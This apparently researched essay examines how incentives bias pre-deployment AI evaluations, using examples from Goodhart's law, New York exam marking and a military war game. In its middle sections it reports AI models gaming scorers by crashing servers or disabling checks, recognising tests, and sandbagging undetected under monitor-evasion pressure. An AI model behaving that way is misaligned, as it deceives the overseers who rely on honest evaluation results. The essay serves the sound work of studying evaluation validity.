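# How evaluator and developer incentives affect the validity of pre-deployment AI evaluations

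## Pre-release evaluations and the people with a stake in them

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards to inform the decision whether to release it. Developers run most of these tests on their own models, and outside organisations run some. Nearly everyone involved stands to gain or lose from the result, which can make it less accurate than a disinterested tester's would be. The same problem existed before AI, for armies testing their plans and weapons and for accountants and safety certifiers paid by their clients.

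NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the simplest kind of evaluation, in which an evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* separates two kinds of safety test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do in hazardous fields, such as how accurately it answers questions about making biological agents, or whether it can find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it resists shutdown, hides information from users, or tells them what they would like to hear. Developers also test safeguards, often by red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's refusals with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. Separate from these tests are capability benchmarks, which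 are fixed sets of tasks in fields such as mathematics or programming. Developers publish the scores at launch so that customers can compare products.

### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

In November 2026, AI companies still did much of the testing of their own models, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, described a typical process in which internal teams assess the model's capabilities and then the mitigations. Third parties may support either stage.

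Outside evaluators, which are organisations separate from the developer, include non-profits such as METR, which studies how far models can act on their own, SecureBio, which tests their abilities in biology, and Transluce, which studies their behaviour. Commercial firms have entered the field too. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Most outsiders have had less access than that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that they typically work through an API, which returns a model's answers but gives no view of the developer's internal systems. An embedded assessment gives outsiders employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. METR piloted one in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own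 AI agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, although critics dispute how much access the four will have.

Governments also run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

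Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that ties decisions about release, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds. Evaluations provide evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can either find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal.

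The company released Astra on 3 September as its first model at that level. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections the company added, including stricter isolation of the model inside the company, encryption of the model's stored versions and monitoring of its full working record. A result of this kind therefore determines whether a model may be released, what the company must build first, and so what the launch will cost.

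### Validity, and who bears the result

Validity is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines construct validity, a term used in psychology, as how far a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. Evaluations also need external validity, which is how well results under test conditions carry over to real use.

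On this definition, validity belongs to the interpretations and uses of a test's scores rather than to the test itself. Specialists in educational testing broadly agree with this view, as *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) explains. For example, if a model fails nine in ten hacking tasks when a tester gives it plain instructions and no tools, the score is fair evidence that a casual user would get little from the model. The same score is poor evidence of what a skilled team could get from it with good software and a month to work.

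Evaluations often have weak validity even before incentives affect them. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from research conferences. About 53% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a contested definition. These are academic benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, and a company's hazard tests may be better or worse. But a loose definition leaves the tester more choices, and a tester with a stake in the result can make each choice to favor the result they want.

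An AI evaluation measures a system, but the assessed party is the people or organisation who bear the consequences of the result. School examinations hide this distinction because the pupil is both the one measured and the one who passes or fails.

Suppose a developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a set of virology tasks, and that these safeguards would take two months to build. The new model scores 46%, so the product team keeps its launch date, a research director keeps a bonus that depends on the date, and the company keeps a contract with a customer who was waiting for the model. The test measures the model, but the model has no career or finances at stake. The assessed party is the team, the director and the company, who would have borne the loss if the score had been 51%. Several of them had some say in how the test was run.

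### Where people can affect a result

People can influence an evaluation's result at seven stages, some well before testing begins and some well after it ends.

- Choice of what to test: someone decides which hazards, which tasks and which version of the model the evaluation covers.
- Elicitation: testers decide how hard to work at drawing out the model's full ability, through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts.
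- Time allowed: the developer usually sets the date on which testers receive the model and the date on which they must finish.
- Scoring: testers fix what counts as success, how to treat refusals and partial answers, and which runs to discard.
- Interpretation: someone turns the number into a claim, such as that the model gives no meaningful help to a novice.
- Publication: the developer or the evaluator chooses which results to print, in what detail and with what redactions.
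- Decision: managers set the result against the threshold, and may reconsider the threshold.

Time is the easiest of these to quantify. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra, and that it received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Elicitation is harder to see from outside and can matter more. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, warns that poor elicitation can understate or overstate a model's abilities. Testers understate them when they do too little elicitation and overstate them when they adjust their prompts on the same questions they later use to report results.

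The number of attempts alone can change a model's score. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in five on each task scores 20% with a single attempt per task and 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, with ten. Both scores are correct, and which one is relevant to the risk depends on whether an attacker could try ten times and recognise a success.

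For this reason the Network advises evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they dropped, and why they made their final choice. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a reporting standard with a similar purpose for chemical and biological tests. Without such records, a reader cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model's limits or to a lack of effort by the evaluators.

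### Pressure in opposite directions

A developer gains from a high score on a capability benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important lever for marketing and as tools that well-resourced institutions use for their own ends. On a hazard test, the developer gains from a low score, because a high one brings delay, costly safeguards or restrictions on who may use the model. In the example above, a company with a product to advertise would rather report 89%, while one with a danger threshold at 50% would rather report 20%. Developers also gain from low scores on propensity tests, since a low rate of deception or sabotage makes release easier. On safeguard tests, they gain from a high score if it measures the share of attacks that the safeguards stop.

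Someone checking whether a benchmark score is inflated looks for training on the test questions, many private trials with only the best one published, and generous grading. A hazard score may instead be too low because the testers made few attempts, gave the model no tools, or used a version that refuses dangerous requests when the aim was to learn what the model could do without refusals. A rule limiting every test to one attempt would help curb inflated benchmark scores but make hazard scores more likely to be too low.

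Both pressures can apply to the same ability. A model that is good at finding security flaws is valuable to people who defend computer systems and dangerous when used by people who attack them. OpenAI presented Astra both as the most capable model it had broadly deployed and as its first at the Critical cyber level. In such a field, it is not obvious in advance whether the developer would prefer a high or low result, and the sales team's preference may differ from that of the team that must build the safeguards.

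A reassuring result that turns out to be wrong can also hurt the developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general pointed to 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A company that foresees such lawsuits has a reason to want accurate hazard scores. That reason is weaker than it seems, because the harm is uncertain and may come years later or fall on other people, while the team is sure to feel the effects of a missed launch date in the same quarter.

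Outside evaluators also have stakes, which can be financial, political or ideological, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes. An evaluator may therefore be biased towards judging a model dangerous as well as towards judging it safe.

### Human incentives and other causes of a wrong result

Testers also make honest mistakes. A provider may serve a faulty copy of the model, or a badly configured template may garble the questions, and the score then falls for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests. Honest mistakes can also raise a score. Errors caused by incentives tend to favour the result that the assessed party wants, which produces a pattern over many evaluations, but in a single evaluation they can look identical to honest mistakes.

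A model can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, searched the centre's old test transcripts for such cases. On an internal set of hacking tasks, models succeeded in at least 4.8% of the logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, models passed by disabling the checks in at least 0.2%. Nobody at the centre wanted these results. If a developer noticed such a loophole in a benchmark and left it open because the score helped a launch, the developer's incentives would also contribute to the inflated score.

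Some models behave differently because they recognise a test. O'Brien cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. This is evidence of what the model can do under adversarial conditions, but it doesn't show whether the model deliberately underperformed unprompted.

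From the outside, a model that recognises tests resembles the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software people had written to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) observes that in documented cases the impulse to deceive has most often come from humans. It also gives a calculation that helps to separate deception by models from deception by people. The calculation assumes even odds that a model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developer would reject, and that a misaligned model would misbehave on 1% of tasks at random. If the model then passes 1,000 tests without a fault, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

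The calculation fails if the model can recognise the tests and behave well only there, because both kinds of model would then produce a clean record. It fails just as badly if staff remove the tests that the model failed, or train it on those 1,000 tasks until it passes. To address the first problem, evaluators need tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary use. More realistic tasks would do little to fix the second, which requires changing who chooses the tests and who reports them. The two problems can also combine, because a team that welcomes a low hazard score has little reason to ask whether the model was holding back.

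Incentives can bias an evaluation even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a hazard test returns a score above the threshold. The team suspects a fault, checks the grading and finds that the grader accepted some wrong answers. Correcting these brings the score below the threshold. Had the first score been low, the team would probably not have checked, and correct answers that the grader had rejected would still count as failures. Each correction is valid, but the errors that remain all favour release.

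Outside evaluators can fall into the same habit. The International Network advises them to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty copy of the model, but it also gives evaluators whose results match the developer's less reason to keep looking than those whose results differ. It is still uncertain how strongly such motivated judgement affects AI evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* calls for research on the question and cites earlier work on auditors and other professionals, which provides most of the evidence.

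An evaluation with a narrow scope can mislead even when every judgement in it is sound. An evaluator may truthfully report that a model gave little help on twenty laboratory tasks, even though the developer chose those tasks or time ran out before the evaluator reached the difficult ones. SecureBio disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its Astra assessment and that the assessment period had been shortened. Readers of that disclosure can give the result less weight, which they could not do if they had heard only that outside experts tested the model before release.

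## Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate government programmes, argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws, one about the indicator and one about the work it describes.

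Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower claim that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The regularity may be genuine, but *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that it depends heavily on the institutions that existed when statisticians collected the data. Suppose that for twenty years spending has risen and fallen with the amount of money in bank accounts. If the central bank then caps the growth of bank accounts, lenders and customers have a reason to move their business into other forms of credit, and spending stops following the accounts.

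Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it mostly anecdotal. People in the Chicago region trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. Some police departments, under pressure to raise their clearance rate (the proportion of crimes solved), avoided recording complaints until they had solved them. They also arranged lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to additional burglaries, including some they had probably not committed. These practices made both the clearance rate and the justice system less reliable.

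In Texarkana, contractors taught underachieving children for a fee that depended on each child's gain in test scores. They taught the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of general learning under normal teaching, but lost this value when the scores became the aim.

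He also saw that an evaluation of a programme easily becomes an evaluation of its directors. He warned that administrators can sabotage an evaluation and will try to if their careers are at stake. He recommended that evaluators refuse to judge individuals at all, and study only policies that any well-intentioned administrator could adopt.

### Quality and gaming ability in one score

Neither law specifies how much information a score loses, or when it loses none. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) provides a mechanism for working this out. In its model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push the action higher. An observer sees only the final action, which reflects both. As the reward for a high action grows, or as manipulation becomes easier,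 the observer learns more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

A simplified case needs only a few lines of algebra. Let an agent have true quality *q* and gaming ability *g*, and let each extra point of score be worth *s* to them. Raising the score by *a* points costs the agent *a*²/(2*g*), so each further point costs more than the one before. The agent stops when the cost of one more point, *a*/*g*, equals the reward *s*. That happens at *a* = *s*·*g*, and the observer sees

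*x* = *q* + *s*·*g*.

Suppose that quality *q* and gaming ability *g* are independent across agents, with variances of 1 and 0.25. At stakes *s*, the variance of the scores is then 1 + 0.25*s*², and quality accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25*s*²) of it. This share is 1 with nothing at stake, 0.8 at *s* = 1, 0.5 at *s* = 2 and 0.2 at *s* = 4. At *s* = 4, the top scorers will mostly be agents who are good at gaming.

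This loss comes from differences in gaming ability. If every agent had the same *g*, all scores would rise by the same amount, and an observer who knew that amount could subtract it and recover each agent's quality exactly. Observers also lose no information in the standard economic model of signalling. In that model, higher-quality agents always find it easier to raise their scores, so they always score higher and an observer can infer their quality from their scores.

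Quality and gaming ability are often correlated, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) discusses examples of both positive and negative correlation. Pupils from richer families tend to be better prepared and to have more help with test technique, so the correlation is positive. Online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also sell worse products, which would make it negative. At *s* = 2, quality explains 50% of the variance in scores if the two traits are independent, 75% if their correlation is 0.5, and 25% if it is −0.5.

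On a hazard test the developer wants a low score, so gaming subtracts points, but the variances are the same. Developers probably differ in how far they are willing and able to lower a hazard score, for instance by limiting elicitation, so a reader comparing low scores from two companies can't correct both by the same amount. If companies that are careless about safety are also careless about testing, the correlation is unfavourable, and the scores are least informative about the developers that most need checking. A large company with skilled staff could just as well be better at both safety and gaming. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common.

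### How much weight to give the score

So far the observer has taken each score at face value. A more careful observer would discount it, and the discount itself changes how people behave. Let the observer estimate an agent's quality as *b* times the score, with both measured from their averages, and let the agent's reward depend on that estimate. One more point of score is now worth *s*·*b* to the agent, so the score becomes *q* + *s*·*b*·*g*. The mean squared error of the estimate is

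(1 − *b*)² + 0.25*s*²*b*⁴.

The first term is the error from discounting real differences in quality. The second is the error from the gaming that still affects the estimate. The results at *s* = 4 are as follows.

| Weight *b* | Share of score variance due to quality | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (face value) | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 (consistent) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 (committed) | 0.59 | 0.46 |
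| 0 (score ignored) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An observer who tried the test when nothing depended on it would have found that scores matched quality perfectly, and might give them a weight of 1. Once the stakes are real, that weight produces four times the error of ignoring the scores and guessing the average for everyone.

The observer could then collect new scores, estimate a new weight, and repeat this each time people change their behaviour. The new estimate would equal the weight already in use only at 0.5, because half the variance in scores is then due to quality. Frankel and Kartik call such a weight a fixed point. It is the best weight for the scores that people produce in response to it, but the observer can reduce the error from 0.50 to about 0.46 by promising beforehand to use a weight of about 0.42 and keeping the promise.

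Lowering the weight slightly from 0.5 reduces error overall. Because 0.5 is already the best weight for the existing scores, a small reduction adds almost no error by itself, and people respond to the lower weight by gaming less, which makes the scores more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is always below any positive fixed point. In their own example, with equal variances for quality and gaming ability and a manipulability of 1, the fixed point is about 0.68 and the best committed weight is about 0.59. When the two traits are independent, the proportional reduction grows as gaming becomes more of a problem, up to a limit of about a fifth.

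The 8% reduction in error in the worked case is modest. Frankel and Kartik show that the reduction can be far larger when quality and gaming ability have a strong negative correlation. For some parameter values, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while a committed weight removes nearly all the error.

The promise is hard to keep. Once people believe the weight will be 0.42 and game less, 59% of the variance in scores reflects quality. The observer could then cut the error further, to about 0.41, by switching to a weight of 0.59. If people foresee the switch, they go back to gaming and the error returns to 0.50. Competition also makes the promise harder to keep, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses business to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do. Customers who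 compare AI models by their benchmark scores are in a similar position, since none of them can commit the others to giving the scores less weight. A regulator can more easily commit itself in advance, although lowering the stakes of an evaluation has drawbacks that this calculation doesn't include.

### Real improvement, extra audiences and cleaner metrics

Frankel and Kartik assume that everything people do to raise their scores is gaming, with no benefit to the observer. This is too pessimistic for many evaluations. A student who studies harder because an exam matters may learn the subject, and the observer wants to know what the student has learned by the end.

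In the worked case, suppose that half of every point an agent gains reflects real improvement, so the observer now cares about a final quality of *q* + *s*·*g*/2. The score explains 90% of the variance in final quality at both *s* = 2 and *s* = 4, compared with 50% and 20% under pure gaming. This assumption is favorable to the score, because the agents who improve most are also the ones who game most, so a high score remains a good sign of both. But it shows how much the argument depends on how agents respond to the stakes. Frankel and Kartik likewise find that their result can reverse if the observer cares enough about gaming ability itself, as a college might if skill at preparing for tests also helps students in later courses.

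When the stakes are high, an AI developer worried about a biology test might remove hazardous material from the training data, which could make the model less dangerous as well as lowering its score. It might instead train the model to refuse questions that resemble those on the test, leaving the knowledge available to anyone who asks differently. The score could fall by the same amount in both cases, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the model's results on unfamiliar questions or after further training.

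Stakes also depend on who sees the result. *Muddled Information* points out that when a new audience is added, the original observers may learn less. Suppose that only a regulator reads a score and that each point is worth 1 to the developer. In the simplest version of the worked case, quality accounts for 80% of the variance. If investors start reading the score too, and this makes each point worth another 1, the share due to quality falls to 50%. The regulator then has a worse measurement, even though it changed nothing. Publishing a company's internal hazard results could have this effect, but it also lets outsiders find mistakes in them, and that benefit may outweigh the lost information.

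Making a score harder to game can increase gaming, according to a theoretical model in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026). The model distinguishes markets where results set prices, such as wages or credit terms, from markets where results allocate a fixed number of places by rank. Where results set prices, a partial improvement to the metric increases gaming if gaming already accounts for most of the variation in scores, because buyers' trust in the metric grows faster than the opportunity for gaming shrinks.

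The worked case behaves the same way at very high stakes. At *s* = 20 the consistent weight is 0.2, and an agent with *g* = 1 makes 20 × 0.2 = 4 units of gaming effort, each of which adds a point. Now suppose the tester closes some loopholes, so that a unit of effort adds only half a point. The scores become more reliable, and the consistent weight rises to about 0.45. The agent's gaming effort then rises to 20 × 0.45 × 0.5, or about 4.5 units. Effort drops below its original level only once the tester has removed more than three-quarters of what a unit could add. The observer still benefits from the partial repair, because the share of variance due to quality rises from 0.2 to about 0.45.

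Gans and Kominers find that improving the metric never backfires when places are allocated by rank. The observer's trust in the scores doesn't change the order of the candidates, so greater trust gives no one more reason to game them. AI benchmarks reward rank through leaderboards, but a high score may also affect what customers will pay or what investors think the developer is worth.

### Scores near the pass mark in New York

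The algebra assumes that every point on the scale earns the same reward. A pass mark, like a risk threshold for an AI model, concentrates the reward on a few points. New York's Regents Examinations, which students must pass to graduate from high school, are a good test of what happens at those points. Officials changed how schools scored the papers, while passing still mattered.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied about 1.6 million core-subject exams that some 515,000 New York City students took between the 2003–04 and 2009–10 school years. On a scale of 0 to 100, students needed 55 for the lowest diploma and 65 for the standard one, and the state gradually withdrew the lower option for most students. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. In mathematics and science, the rules required them to re-mark any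 exam that first scored between 60 and 64.

Without manipulation, the number of exam papers at each score should change smoothly as scores rise. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and compared it with the actual numbers near those marks. Too few papers fell just below each mark, and too many fell at or just above it. Dee and colleagues estimate from these differences that teachers raised the scores of about 44% of the papers that would otherwise have narrowly failed, or about 6% of all papers.

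In mathematics and science, nearly all the surplus papers scored exactly 55 or 65, so teachers had added just the points that the student needed. Honest correction of marking errors doesn't explain this, because teachers would have had to correct only the errors that had cost a student marks, and stop at the pass mark. A team that rechecks a hazard test only when the result is above the threshold makes the same kind of one-sided correction. State tests for younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no such jump.

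The teachers' own interests seem to have had little to do with the manipulation. Teachers manipulated 60% of the papers near the pass marks before federal and city programmes began to judge schools by their results, and 42% afterwards. Manipulation was about as common in schools under pressure to improve as in successful ones. In a randomised experiment that offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting performance targets, the rate was 41% in those schools and 44% in the others. Dee and colleagues conclude that the teachers were mainly trying to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Career incentives may matter more elsewhere, as in the examinations of American nuclear missile officers.

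The stakes for the students still mattered. Manipulation of scores around 55 declined over the years as that mark became less important for graduation, which the researchers think is the most likely reason for the change. Earlier research that they cite is mixed on the stakes for teachers. A study of Chicago elementary schools found that small changes in incentives strongly affected cheating, while a study of a bonus scheme for teachers in Israel found no effect on manipulation. Checking only for a marker's financial interest may therefore miss a bias that comes from sympathy with the people the result affects.

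Schools also differed in how often they manipulated scores near the pass marks, as the argument about gaming ability requires. The rate was 24% at the tenth percentile of schools and 56% at the ninetieth. A subject's rate in one period predicted its rate in the next much better when the same teachers remained, so part of this difference came from the teachers who did the marking. Because of this variation, a college or employer couldn't have corrected for generous marking by subtracting the same number of points from every student's score.

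The *Wall Street Journal* reported on the suspicious scores in February 2011. In May, the state's Board of Regents ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that fell just short. In 2012, the city tried out central marking, in which teachers from other schools mark the papers, at about half of its high schools. It extended the practice to all of them in 2013. The table gives the share of papers near the 65 mark that teachers raised in each June session.

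| June session | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |

The remaining 0.4% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By June 2013, with central marking everywhere, manipulation appeared to have stopped. The newspaper reports, as well as the ban, may have contributed to the fall in 2011, since teachers now knew that others were examining the scores. The comparison in 2012 is cleaner, because teachers in both groups of schools had seen the same reports and worked under the same ban. Dee and colleagues caution that central marking might not have been enough if the state had still allowed re-marking. The reforms made the scores more accurate by reducing markers' opportunity to help students, for whom passing remained just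 as important.

More accurate scores were not better for every student. The researchers used the timing of the reforms to estimate that a raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because these students moved on without a solid grounding in the introductory material. After the reforms, most students who narrowly failed retook the examination. Many of them passed within two years, and some scored well above the pass mark.

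## Military exercises and tests shaped to succeed

New York's teachers changed marks after the students had written their papers. Organisers can also shape a test's result before or during the test, by arranging the conditions to produce the result they want. Such staging requires no false records, because the test really does produce the result that the organisers report.

Organisers of training exercises routinely arrange the conditions. An army that wants its medics to practise on mass casualties writes the casualties into the plan, and nobody later cites them as evidence of what the enemy could do. The exercise becomes staged when someone reports a scripted outcome as a finding. Validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from an exercise, so the same exercise can be sound evidence on one question and staged on another. A landing that the organisers have guaranteed can still show whether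 a commander's communications work in flight, but not whether the landing would have succeeded against an enemy trying to stop it.

### Unified Vision 2001

Around 2000, the US Joint Forces Command was responsible for developing new ways for the American services to fight together. Its main idea was "rapid decisive operations", which Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, describes in *Millennium Challenge 2002* as ending a conflict quickly by combining superior information with every instrument of national power. The idea included effects-based operations, in which commanders choose actions for their effect on the enemy's will and ability to resist, and consider economic and diplomatic pressure alongside weapons. Commanders would rely on an operational net assessment, an analysis of the enemy that links possible actions to their likely effects.

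The command tested these ideas in May 2001 in an experiment named Unified Vision. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the enemy commander. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) recounts that the control group, which ran the game and ruled on its results, told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. The American commander had never known where the missiles were, but the control group assumed that future American sensors would find them.

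The new concept was supposed to provide detailed knowledge of the enemy, among other things, so the control group had assumed something that the experiment should have tested. According to Zenko, the command then told Congress that the experiment had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper objected and was promised that the next year's experiment would be honest and allow free play.

Officials remembered Unified Vision differently. In *Pre-9-11 Exercise Forecasted First War of 21st Century* (Garamone, 2002), Dave Ozolek, who had helped to run the command's experiments, said that Nostradamus couldn't have predicted the first battle of the next war more closely. He was talking about the scenario, a major threat from the Middle East. The scenario may well have been a good forecast, but that is no evidence that the concept would have worked in it.

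### The plan for Millennium Challenge

The next experiment, Millennium Challenge 2002, ran from 24 July to 15 August. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at nine live and 17 simulation sites. In a scenario set in 2007, a "Blue" American team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell faced a "Red" opposing force of 90 under Van Riper.

Van Riper set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report dated three days before the experiment ended. The public could not read it until 2024, when the Pentagon released a redacted version, eleven years after the researcher Nate Jones requested it (National Security Archive, 2024).

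The experiment had a hypothesis that evidence could have refuted. According to Myers, it was that a better joint headquarters using an operational net assessment and effects-based operations would enable the American force of 2007 to conduct rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy. But the command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined the experiment's success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. The plan did not provide for rejecting the concept, however badly it performed.

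The command was also testing its own concepts. Major General Dean Cash told reporters at a Pentagon briefing in September 2002 that his directorate had developed the concepts and designed the experiments that tested them (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, transcript, 2002).

Some of the conditions favoured Blue from the start. Red had to justify in detail every capability it wanted. Blue received weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, such as an airborne laser. Van Riper wrote that the simulation was too coarse to show the effect of most of these differences, but that all of them would have significantly affected the assessment in a more detailed simulation. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in shooting down ballistic missiles.

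The limits on night fighting had a clearer effect. From 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., Red could make no significant attack except in response to Blue. The control group explained that Blue had too few staff to operate the simulation round the clock. It changed the rules on 28 July and again on 29 July. Zenko describes a rule that stopped both sides from attacking at night, but the 29 July message that Van Riper quotes allowed Blue, but not Red, to start a fight on land. Van Riper judged the original limit a significant obstacle to assessing the concept, and the later changes only a minor one.

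### Nineteen ships or four

Early in the experiment, Blue gave Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an American attack was coming and struck first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Zenko puts the losses at 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

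A retired navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged the damage for the experiment. The control group overruled him and declared only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper reports that the group arrived at this figure by working out the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* (*Washington Post*, 2024) reports that an adjudicator also ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare. A ruling about realism can improve a measurement, but setting losses by how many ships the next event needs does not measure how many would have survived.

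The figure of 19 had faults too. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, told reporters that the simulated ships had taken their positions from real ships, which had to stay in peacetime lanes close to the coast. The navy would normally have kept the fleet over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Another fault had prevented Blue's missiles from intercepting missiles that Red launched from aircraft. The retired officer corrected for it by removing every hit by such a missile, which reduced the losses by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, but this did not account for the fleet's position.

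So neither number is a good estimate of what Red's attack would have done to a fleet further out at sea. The organisers could have moved the simulated fleet there, let Red attack again and recorded the result before restoring the ships for the landings. Kernan himself said the advantage of simulation was being able to stop, reset and repeat an event until they had the data.

The best-known precedent is Japan's war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942. An October 2002 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* says, without citing a source, that several Japanese carriers sank in the game and that the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. The story usually comes from *Midway*, a 1950s book by two former Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. In their version, dice rolls sank two carriers, and the admiral presiding over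 the game reduced the number of hits himself. Historians have since found Fuchida unreliable on other parts of the battle. Even if the book describes the ruling accurately, the admiral's motive is uncertain, since he may have sincerely thought that the dice overstated what bombers could do.

### Control of Red passes to the director

Millennium Challenge included live landings by paratroopers and marines, which could go ahead only if Blue had first weakened Red's defences. By 29 July, Blue had not weakened them enough. The exercise director then began sending orders for Red's forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff.

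Van Riper reproduces some of the messages, in which the control group ordered Red's operators to switch on air-defence radars and absorb Blue's strikes on them. If the strikes failed, the operators would turn off the surviving defences in the simulation. The control group also forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser. He wrote that Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who could win after that, and that the control group designed most encounters to produce the outcome it wanted.

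The table lists some of its decisions across the whole experiment, with the reasons that Van Riper or the organisers recorded.

| Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Red may not shoot down an airliner carrying Blue troops or supplies | The computer handling Blue's deployment had too little memory to stop or change its run |
| Red may not use chemical weapons | The enemy commander's character would not allow it; Blue would need a response above the exercise's level of secrecy; the transport aircraft could not wait for the chemicals to clear |
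| Red's troops surrender on two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four, and its staff needed to concentrate on planning for two |
| The control group writes the Red commander's location into the scenario each day from 5 August | Blue's sensors could not find him, and the plan required a successful raid on him on 9 August |

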